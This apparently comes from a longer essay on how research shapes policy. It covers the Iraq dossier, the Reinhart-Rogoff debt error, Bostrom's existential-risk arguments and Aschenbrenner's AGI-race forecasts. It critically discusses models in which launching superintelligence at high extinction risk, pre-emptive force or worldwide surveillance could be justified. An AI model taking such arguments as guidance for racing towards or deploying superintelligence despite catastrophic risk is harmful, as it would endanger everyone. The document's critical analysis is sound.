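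Butler's committee found "no evidence of deliberate distortion" of the JIC's reports and concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the "outer limits" of the available intelligence but not beyond them. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also thought the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without clarification, because people later suspected that the government had included it for its "eye-catching character". Index on Censorship objects that the committee only reprinted Blair's foreword in an appendix, without assessing it. Blair had written there that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The objection is fair, because "sporadic and patchy" intelligence could not have established that beyond doubt.

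After the war, investigators found that Iraq had not had significant, if any, stocks of chemical or biological weapons fit for use (RFE/RL, 2004). On the day the Butler committee's findings came out, Blair told Parliament that he fully accepted its conclusions (Hansard, 2004).

The dossier probably did little to change Blair's own mind. In July 2002, two months before it appeared, he had written to President Bush that he would be with him "whatever". The government produced it for a sceptical public, a symbolic use in which the JIC's name supplied what Butler called a "badge of objectivity" (quoted in Salon, 2004). The missing caveats could still have mattered in Parliament, which voted for war by 412 to 149 in March 2003, but nobody can say how many members would have voted differently if they had read them.

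The Iraq Inquiry agreed with Butler that it was a mistake to combine the JIC's assessment with the government's argument for action, because the two need different kinds of writing. The JIC made a simpler change after 2004, adding a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence to the front page of every assessment, according to its former chairman, John Scarlett, whose evidence appears in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. The box puts the caveats next to the main judgements, where a minister with little time will see them. The minister's staff can still leave them out of the next document, and the Iraq Inquiry found that officials had continued to omit caveats from briefings after the dossier, right up to the war.

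### The democratic peace

When investigators failed to find the weapons, Bush and his supporters relied more on the argument that a democratic Iraq would make the region peaceful. The argument was based partly on research on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies have rarely or never fought wars against each other. Bruce Russett, a Yale political scientist, did much of that research.

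Russett (2005), in *Bushwhacking the Democratic Peace*, complained that the Bush administration was using democratic peace theory to justify the Iraq war after the event, although spreading democracy did not seem to have been a main aim beforehand. The theory concerns countries that are already democracies and does not imply that an invader can turn a dictatorship into one. Russett noted that most scholars in the field did not endorse trying. Such attempts seldom succeed and usually cost a great deal, and conditions in Iraq were unpromising even for a competent occupation. United Nations peacekeepers and regional organisations had a better record of helping countries become democratic.

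In an essay for the magazine *Commonweal*, Russett compared the theory's fate to that of the atomic scientists, who had worked on a bomb to defeat Hitler and then saw it used on Japan. The comparison somewhat overstates the theory's influence, because by Russett's own account the United States would have invaded Iraq without the political scientists, whereas it could not have bombed Hiroshima without the physicists.

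### Debt above 90 per cent

The 2008 financial crisis left many governments with large debts, and they had to decide how soon to begin austerity, which means cutting spending or raising taxes. In January 2010 two American economists released a working paper that seemed to show how much debt was too much.

In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff (2010) assembled debt records for 44 countries, going back up to two centuries. For 20 rich countries between 1946 and 2009, they sorted each country's years into four groups by government debt relative to gross domestic product (GDP) and compared economic growth across the groups. Economies shrank by an average of 0.1 per cent a year when debt was above 90 per cent of GDP, and grew by about 3 to 4 per cent a year in the groups with less debt. Median growth, which a few extreme cases affect much less than the average, was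 about one percentage point lower in the most indebted group.

Reinhart and Rogoff chose the boundaries of 30, 60 and 90 per cent themselves, so a drop in growth could show up only at one of those figures. But they wrote that debt had no clear connection with growth until it "reaches a threshold of 90 percent". *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), a summary from the NBER, the research institute that published the working paper, said that growth typically slows "when" debt reaches 90 per cent.

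In August, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) tried to correct the impression in *Debt and growth revisited*. They wrote that they did not expect growth to be normal with debt at 89 per cent of GDP and poor at 91 per cent. They compared their threshold to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, since a car crash does not go from unlikely at 54 to nearly certain at 56. Such a threshold can be useful without marking a real break, as with the computing thresholds in later AI laws. But readers need to know that somebody chose the number for convenience, and few politicians mentioned this.

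Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the House budget committee, wrote in his 2013 budget plan that the study had "found conclusive empirical evidence" that public debt above 90 per cent of GDP harms growth. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that Ryan offered no other evidence on the point, and that George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, often cited the research as an influence on their thinking.

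### How 2.2 became −0.1

Thomas Herndon was a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and he could not reproduce the published figures from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website. His teachers, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, assumed at first that the mistake was his. Pollin later recalled, in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), that it took about a month of pressing him before they believed it. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet. With all the data, and every year of high debt counting equally, average growth above 90 per cent was 2.2 per cent:

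| Debt as a share of GDP | Average growth, published | Average growth, recalculated | Median growth, published | Median growth, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The famous mistake was a spreadsheet formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, leaving out the first five countries alphabetically: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Belgium's omission mattered most, because its debt had been above 90 per cent of GDP for 25 years, during which its economy grew by an average of 2.6 per cent a year.

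The spreadsheet was also missing data for some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debts. New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7, 11.9 and 10.8 per cent in three of its four missing years and shrank by 9.9 per cent in the other. The only high-debt year left for New Zealand was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 per cent. The spreadsheet still included the American figures for the late 1940s, when the economy was shrinking after the war.

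The third problem was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's high-debt years and then averaged the countries. Britain spent 19 years with debt above 90 per cent of GDP and grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year. New Zealand had only one year in the high-debt sample, but it counted as much as Britain's 19 and made up one-seventh of the result. Somebody also miscopied New Zealand's growth that year as −7.9 per cent instead of −7.6.

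Herndon and colleagues calculated the effect of each problem alone and in combination:

| Problems included | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

Each of the three problems alone would have lowered the average by only 0.3 percentage points. The damage came from two of them together. The missing years left New Zealand with one terrible year, and the weighting made that year count as much as two decades of British data. The "Excel error" blamed in reports was therefore one of the smaller causes.

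### The authors' reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error on the night they received the paper. In *Debt, Growth and the Austerity Debate*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) "vehemently" denied leaving data out selectively. In a technical appendix (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013), they explained that they had been piecing together old records and had left out figures they did not yet trust. They had also left out Spain in the 1960s, which would have strengthened their case because it had little debt and grew by over 6 per cent a year. That omission is good evidence against deliberate selection, but it does not excuse publishing an average that depended so heavily on one year in New Zealand.

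They defended the weighting as normal practice that stops one country's peculiarities from dominating, and they had a point. One year's growth resembles the next, so Britain's 19 years are not 19 separate experiments. Herndon and colleagues concede that this could justify giving long episodes less than full weight, but it could hardly justify giving 19 years the same weight as one.

Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, complained that the critics had picked the worst-looking of four estimates. The median had always been Reinhart and Rogoff's preferred figure, and a longer paper had already replaced the six-page conference note. That paper, *Debt Overhangs* by Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff (2012), covered only periods when debt stayed above 90 per cent for at least five years. They found 26 such periods, lasting 23 years on average, with growth of 2.3 per cent a year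 against 3.5 per cent at other times.

If debt caused all of that gap, an economy would end such a period almost a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been, but nobody has shown that debt caused it. A recession cuts tax revenue and pushes debt up, so slow growth produces high debt as well as the reverse. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote in August 2010 that causation ran both ways, and later argued that 23 years was too long for recessions to be the whole explanation. But a long period of slow growth with some other cause would look much the same.

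The dispute badly weakened the claim that growth drops sharply once debt passes 90 per cent of GDP. Herndon and colleagues split the top group in two and found growth of 2.4 per cent where debt was between 90 and 120 per cent of GDP and 1.6 per cent where it was higher, a gradual decline with no sharp drop. Between 2000 and 2009, countries with debt above 90 per cent grew slightly faster than those between 60 and 90. Reinhart and Rogoff's own corrected medians fell by only 0.4 percentage points at the 90 per cent threshold.

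Both economists also said they had never called for austerity in a slump. In *Debt, Growth, and Reality*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) pointed out that their research papers made no policy recommendations, and that elsewhere they had supported stimulus and debt write-offs. They had never advised Ryan, and President Obama's economists had drawn on their work too. But they had not discouraged the alarm. In the August 2010 column that contained the speed-limit comparison, they wrote that dismissing debt worries was like ignoring an elephant in the room.

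### Would governments have cut anyway?

In *Public debt, GDP growth, and austerity*, Pollin calls the 2010 paper an "intellectual bulwark" for austerity and quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who thought it might have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper. Neither claim shows that a government changed its budget because of the paper.

The order of events suggests the main decisions did not depend on the paper. David Cameron, the leader of Osborne's party, announced an "age of austerity" in April 2009, nine months before the working paper came out. Ryan had published a plan for deep cuts to future spending in 2008. European Union rules had limited deficits and debt since the 1990s, capping debt at 60 per cent of GDP. Greece had little choice by the spring of 2010, because investors would no longer lend to it at a rate it could afford and its rescuers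 demanded cuts in return for their loans.

The correction did not reverse these policies either. Osborne kept cutting spending after April 2013, and the House of Representatives passed another Ryan budget the following year. Osborne and Ryan fit the tests for symbolic use well, because both held their positions before they had the research and kept them after it turned out to be wrong. The paper may still have affected how far or how fast some governments cut spending, by making opponents of austerity look reckless.

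Herndon and colleagues claimed only that policymakers could no longer defend austerity by saying that growth falls sharply once debt passes 90 per cent of GDP. Governments that wanted to cut spending still cited interest payments, nervous lenders or the size of the state.

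## Philosophical arguments about existential risk, 2002–2026

Thomas Herndon could check the claim about government debt by recalculating it. Philosophical arguments about existential risk also produce striking numbers, but these depend heavily on whose lives count, and no data can settle that. On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only for how it affects people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the good lives of people whose existence depends on our choice. Extinction is much worse on the impersonal view because it prevents every life that would have come later.

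Nick Bostrom compares options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and looking for the highest total. In 2003, he counted all future people and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026, he used the same method but counted only people alive now, and found that building superintelligence soon could be worth a large risk of killing everyone.

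### A delay of ten million years

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) begins with the possible lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. Bostrom estimated that if an advanced civilisation used their energy to run human minds on computers, about 10³⁸ possible lives would be lost for each century of delay in settling the supercluster. If people had to live in ordinary bodies, the supercluster could still support about 10²³ of them.

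Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, although his argument can seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause or prevent would last years or decades. Extinction would lose the whole future. One percent of a billion-year future is ten million years, so Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

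The conclusion holds only if the value of lives adds up without limit, future lives are mostly good and the delay makes humanity safer. In another paper from the same year, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom doubted that delaying superintelligence would make humanity safer. He expected somebody to build it eventually, and thought it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. The total risk therefore seemed lowest if somebody built it as soon as possible, with great care. The impersonal view favours whatever makes long-term survival most likely, and whether that means waiting depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime.

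"Astronomical Waste" also briefly considered the person-affecting view. Bostrom wrote that people who hold it should accept a modified version of his conclusion. They have more reason to care about speed, because people alive now will benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. He developed this argument at length 23 years later.

### Striking first and watching everyone

Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002), published a year before "Astronomical Waste", defined the term and listed ways humanity might end. In it, he recommends that countries stay ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort. He gives the example of a laboratory that has built a machine able to assemble almost anything atom by atom, at a time when other laboratories will soon have one too. In this scenario, such machines make it easy to build tiny self-copying devices that could destroy all life, and much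 harder to build a defence against them.

Bostrom argued that in that situation responsible countries would have to control the technology until a defence was ready. They should first try to persuade any country that refused to join, and then put pressure on it. If this failed and doing nothing would very probably lead to an existential catastrophe, they would have to use force, even against a country that had attacked nobody. They should use no more force than necessary, and they might owe the country's people compensation.

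"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself as a whole. He defines devastation as a catastrophe at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

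In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom considered a technology that would let any small group kill millions with easily available materials. The police would have to stop every attempt, and he described the surveillance this might take. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and software would flag suspicious behaviour to human officers. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought nobody could be confident it was false. He also warned that such a system could entrench a tyranny, and treated the hypothesis as one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations.

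The journal *Global Policy* prints a box of policy implications with its articles. In the box for his article, Bostrom writes that a general ability to cope with inventions of this kind would require real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention appears. The claim is still conditional, but the box does not mention tyranny, and many officials would read only the box.

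In both papers Bostrom states his conditions clearly, but officials could not tell whether those conditions were met before they had to act. In 2002 he wrote that waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger was not an option, because the demonstration might itself be the catastrophe. That may be true of some dangers, but it also means a government would have to attack another country or start surveilling its own people because of a prediction. Such predictions can be wrong even when officials are confident in them, as they were before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

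### What a government could justify

In 2013 Bostrom used more cautious assumptions. He supposed that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people at a time live there for a billion years. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. According to a passage Häggström quotes, cutting existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

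In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström worried that politicians might come to see Bostrom's argument as "a guide to policy worth taking literally". He imagined the head of the CIA telling the president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. On Bostrom's figures, removing that risk is worth a millionth of 10¹⁶ lives, or ten billion. Germany has about 80 million people, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might decide to kill them all. The one percent doctrine would not have required him to act, because the odds are far below one percent.

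A more careful president would notice that a nuclear attack on Germany would raise the risk of human extinction by far more than one in a million, so the attack would be unjustified by Bostrom's own arithmetic. But someone has to think to include that risk in the calculation, and a government that wants to attack has a motive to leave it out.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who takes extinction seriously, made the broader objection in "The Hinge of History" (2021). He wrote that looking at the world's problems in this way can make all of them except extinction seem almost insignificant, and can provide a rationale for "doing almost anything" to improve humanity's chances. He pointed out that Marx never expected a regime to terrorise people in his name. Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people now, such as education and relief from poverty, which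 would be worth having even if this is not a turning point in history.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised their own field in "Democratising Risk" (2021). They argued that its most influential approach combines the study of how humanity might die out with a moral outlook that few people share, and that it recommends dangerous remedies. They also warned that governments could misuse the approach by treating every extinction risk as an emergency that justifies exceptional powers. They wanted researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of its causes, and to let the wider public help decide what to do about it.

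*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". Under this definition, a disaster that causes mass suffering around the world falls into a lesser category if humanity eventually recovers. This ranking makes sense on the impersonal view, but it seems poorly suited to a health ministry.

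Singer, Cremer and Kemp were writing about what governments might do. They did not show that any government had gone to war or built a surveillance system because of a philosophy paper. Philosophers can also reply, as Bostrom did in a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, that it can be valuable to work out what follows from a theoretical position, and that academic philosophers do this all the time without endorsing the position.

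That is a good defence of "Astronomical Waste", whose main conclusion is explicitly about what utilitarians should do. It is a weaker defence of the 2002 passage. There Bostrom described a hypothetical situation, but he argued in his own voice that the public should accept the case for pre-emptive force before it arose, so that democracies could act in time.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper, Bostrom counts only people alive today and asks what would give them the longest and best lives. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left.

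He then supposes that a superintelligence that does what people want would cure ageing. In rich countries, about 0.07 per cent of people in their early twenties die each year. Somebody who faced that risk every year for ever would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

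(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is below about 97 per cent.

At a risk of 96 per cent, the average person could expect 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 more years, which is better than 40. But this figure averages a 96 per cent chance of dying immediately and a 4 per cent chance of living for many centuries. Few people would take that bet, as Bostrom acknowledges when he later adds risk aversion to the model.

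The limit also depends on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest worthwhile risk drops from 97 to 33 per cent. It rises again if life after superintelligence would also be better:

| Quality of life after superintelligence | Limit if people live 1,400 more years | Limit if people live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
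| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom notes in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A LessWrong reader noticed that, under the simple model, a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would therefore score the same as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could have children.

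Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from letting technology advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are fair, but the simple model includes neither. An official who used its 97 per cent figure would be relying on a calculation that gives no weight to whether humanity survives.

### When to launch

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer, but some of them die in the meantime. Write m₀ for the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (2.5 per cent), m₁ for the risk after a successful launch (0.07 per cent), p₀ for the risk of catastrophe if the launch were today, and r for the rate at which research reduces that risk. If the launch comes after t years, a person can expect to live for

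(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

more years. The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive for it, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Until the best time to launch, another year of research adds more to a person's chance of reaching the long life than the year's ordinary dangers take away. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk that launching would kill everyone is about 19 per cent.

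This is nearly the same rule as the one in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, but there the cost of waiting is the background risk to humanity as a whole. In Bostrom's model, it is the chance that an individual dies of anything at all, including old age. The table compares the two rules for an AI risk that starts at 50 per cent, with an illustrative background risk to humanity of 0.1 per cent a year:

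| Remaining AI risk that research removes each year | Best for the life expectancy of people alive now | Best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now, at 50% risk | Wait 170 years, launch at 9% |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years, launch at 19% | Wait 38 years, launch at 0.9% |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years, launch at 3.4% | Wait 8.4 years, launch at 0.1% |

Both columns assume the same facts about AI. If research is slow, a government that cares about people alive now should launch AI immediately, while one that cares about humanity's survival should wait until everyone now alive has died.

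Small changes in values also affect the best launch date. Another LessWrong reader programmed Bostrom's model and supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and research that removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date moved from 8 months to 11 years away. The risk at launch fell from about 19 to 6 per cent, and people could still expect to live for another 1,008 years.

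Bostrom concludes that his further refinements do not overturn the basic result, but this depends on research being fairly fast. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, of which research removes 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years in the basic model, 11.3 if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, 6.7 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and 8.4 if people are risk-averse as well. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately in the basic model, wait 29 years once discounting is added, launch immediately once the better life is added, and wait 4.4 years once risk aversion is added. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

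The best launch date also varies among people alive now. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy child has more to lose from an early one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier date, because people who are poor, old or sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom gives much less attention to other ways of living longer. He finds that a steep fall in ordinary death rates would justify longer pauses, but he does not estimate how likely such a fall is. When a LessWrong reader complained about this, he agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. A health minister would want such an estimate before accepting any risk of extinction for the sake of longer lives.

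### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The slogan comes from a more detailed model with two phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so they make moderate progress on safety. Bostrom expects very fast progress in the first weeks or months after they have the real system, fast progress for about another year and then a slowdown. A pause is therefore most useful just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely. In many versions of the model, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and speeding up AGI development beforehand can be worthwhile.

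This is a reasonable guess about how safety research might go, but the slogan depends on it. The second half of the slogan is also harder to follow than the first. Companies are already racing towards AGI, but to slow down at the end, somebody has to be able to stop, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. A government that followed the advice to move fast at first might be unable to slow down later.

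After presenting the models, Bostrom writes that they do not imply any particular policy, and he repeats this just before the slogan. He then lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, for example by driving research underground or leading to a permanent ban. He mentions a couple of possible benefits, such as more money for safety research, but gives no comparable list of ways hurrying could go wrong.

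He also compares three kinds of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead, and sees more dangers in a government moratorium or an international ban. A reader could reasonably take these policy judgements as advice, despite the disclaimer just before them. Both disclaimers are in the last six pages of a thirty-page text.

### The argument on LessWrong

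Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, where many readers work on AI risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, objected to the choice of the person-affecting view. He compared it to asking what someone should do if they do not want to die and do not mind killing others to avoid it. He wrote that any earlier generation that followed the same reasoning would have risked humanity's future for a tiny chance of immortality. He thought the moral assumption settled the answer and the equations added little.

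Bostrom answered that the assumption was in the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. He added that governments usually make an even narrower assumption, since they care mostly about their own citizens. They spend much more on people alive now than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave debts for later generations to pay.

Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. He is right, and Bostrom is right that governments do not behave as if distant generations counted equally. The public seems to mix the two views. A commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. In the same research, more people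 judged it uniquely bad when asked to think about the long-term consequences.

Habryka also objected to how the paper was written. He said it did not keep to the form "if X, then Y", though he had no objection to working out what follows from a moral view. His example was a sentence near the end, where Bostrom says the right analogy for superintelligence is "not Russian roulette but surgery for a serious condition". The sentence does not limit the comparison to the person-affecting view.

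The paragraph around that sentence begins by saying that the analysis takes a person-affecting perspective, and the abstract names that perspective straight after making the same comparison. But in the introduction Bostrom makes the comparison without mentioning the perspective, just after saying that the choice must be weighed both for people alive today and "for humanity as a whole". The comparison fails for humanity as a whole, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Habryka's criticism is therefore correct about the introduction, where it matters most.

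Surgery requires the patient's consent, and Häggström argues that anyone who wants to build superintelligence should first have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can use it to disown conclusions that the rest of the paper encourages. Bostrom told his critics on LessWrong that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but that he thought it might be one part of a more plausible view. That is a good reason to study it, but Bostrom never states it this plainly in the paper.

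Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, predicted that people would quote the paper to suggest that faster is better, then retreat to a narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom said that this was plausible. He wrote that he had no particular talent for staying "on message" and thought that trying much harder would remove whatever value his work had.

### How the paper travelled

Bostrom had reason to expect this because it had happened to him before. According to the LessWrong post *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he spent about four-fifths of an earlier interview on existential risk, then said near the end that it would be a tragedy if people became so worried that they never built AGI. The post describes how people who wanted AGI as fast as possible reacted to that remark.

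In 2026, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted only Bostrom's abstract, so its readers saw the slogan without either disclaimer. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), by a writer who favours faster AI development, kept nearly all the paper's limits, including the one on policy. The same article reports that Beff Jezos, a leader of the effective accelerationism movement, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration, and that the philosopher Émile Torres condemned the paper as abhorrent. Jezos and Torres both took the paper as a statement of what Bostrom wants.

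Journalists often stated the limits of the paper's argument but then disregarded them. The headline of Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk We Have to Take* turns a conditional result into an instruction. Yet the article quotes a *Wired* interview in which Bostrom says he has been very concerned about the loss of future generations, but that this paper addresses "a different question". The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) that a 96 per cent chance of extinction would be mathematically justifiable under the paper's logic, but also that Bostrom does not recommend an immediate launch.

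The Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi presented lifespans of 1,400 years as a prediction by Bostrom, a former Oxford professor, when they were an assumption in his paper. It also reported that he wants to wait until superintelligence is completely safe and then launch it without a second's delay. In most of the paper's models, however, the best time to launch is while some risk remains.

These readers' accounts of the paper show what an official might hear about it second-hand. None of the readers was making policy, so their accounts are not evidence that the paper has changed a government's decision.

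Bostrom stated his main assumption openly in the subtitle, the abstract and a separate section. But the abstract calls it "a person-affecting stance" without explaining that this gives no weight to anyone born later. The table of break-even risks is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", although Bostrom told a LessWrong reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The PDF on Bostrom's website lacks the warning about omitted factors that opens the forum version. The PDF also says it is "clear" that people alive now would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the forum version says this is "plausible".

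The caveats were therefore enough for a philosopher who read the whole paper, but not for an official who read only the abstract. Better caveats would not have changed Futurism's headline, since its writer had the necessary quotation and used it, but they would have helped fair-minded readers with little time. If the abstract had said that the results ignore future generations and are not a policy recommendation, Marginal Revolution would have reprinted that too.

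## AI forecasts and the race with China, 2024–2026

Bostrom wrote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly for philosophers and AI researchers, but other writers on superintelligence wanted to reach policymakers in Washington. Between June 2024 and April 2025 they published three works: a forecast that ended with a call for a government project, a strategy modelled on nuclear deterrence, and a story set mostly in 2027. In all three, rivalry with China makes it hard for America to go slowly.

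### Straight lines on a graph

Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and published a 165-page essay online that June. To most people, he seemed to appear overnight (Fortune, 2025). He has since raised a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion based on the essay's ideas, so he now has a financial stake in them as well as a reputational one.

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, forecast AI that could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, superintelligence soon afterwards, and a government project to build it by 2027 or 2028. The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, gives the reasoning. OpenAI's models went from barely stringing sentences together in 2019 (GPT-2) to passing most school exams in 2023 (GPT-4). Over those years the company used far more computing power to train them, and better algorithms made that power go further. Aschenbrenner multiplied the two and projected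 them forward:

| Growth in | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years after GPT-4 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times |
| Both together | 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |

He put the long-run trend at roughly a threefold increase a year for each. Together, they give an increase of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. His best guess was ten times higher because it also assumed that somebody would build a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more by the end of 2027, which he thought plausible but less certain than a smaller one.

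Aschenbrenner had no such figures for the next step. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size would lead to something like an expert. He expected further gains from letting models use computers, remember more and work for weeks at a time, but could not measure those gains on the same scale.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) stated that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", but also that "the error bars are large" and that there was a very real chance of progress stalling as companies ran out of text to train on. An official could accurately quote either the forecast or the caveats. Two months later, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) warned that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

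Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up fairly well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, May 2026) found that his forecasts about computing and energy had done better than his political ones. *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation from March 2026, counted revenue as the clearest miss. He had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure so far was $60 billion. One commenter on the evaluation said that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad. Another thought he had done well overall, except perhaps on the race with China, which was central to the essay.

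### What a lead would be worth

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, using the 1991 Gulf War as his example. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against at least 20,000 Iraqis. He argues that if billions of automated scientists compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

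The arithmetic works for a lead of two or three years, since at ten times the normal speed of progress, a two-year lead is worth twenty years. But a two-month lead is worth only twenty months, and an army does not overwhelm its enemy because its tanks are twenty months newer. For a three-month lead to be worth twenty years, progress would have to be eighty times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner does say that a lead of months would be decisive only if AI improves itself very rapidly, and that unknown frictions could slow progress. Building factories and testing weapons are obvious sources of delay.

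Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let a country find and destroy even hidden submarines and mobile launchers before they could fire. But even if an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. The attacker would then have to rely on missile defences, which Aschenbrenner expects to be nearly impenetrable by that time.

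His case for hurrying depends on these claims. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, neither side can risk coming second, and he calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". Both sides would have more room to bargain if small leads mattered less. He wants the lead partly so that America can give up some of it, for instance by pausing for six months to check that its AI is safe. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

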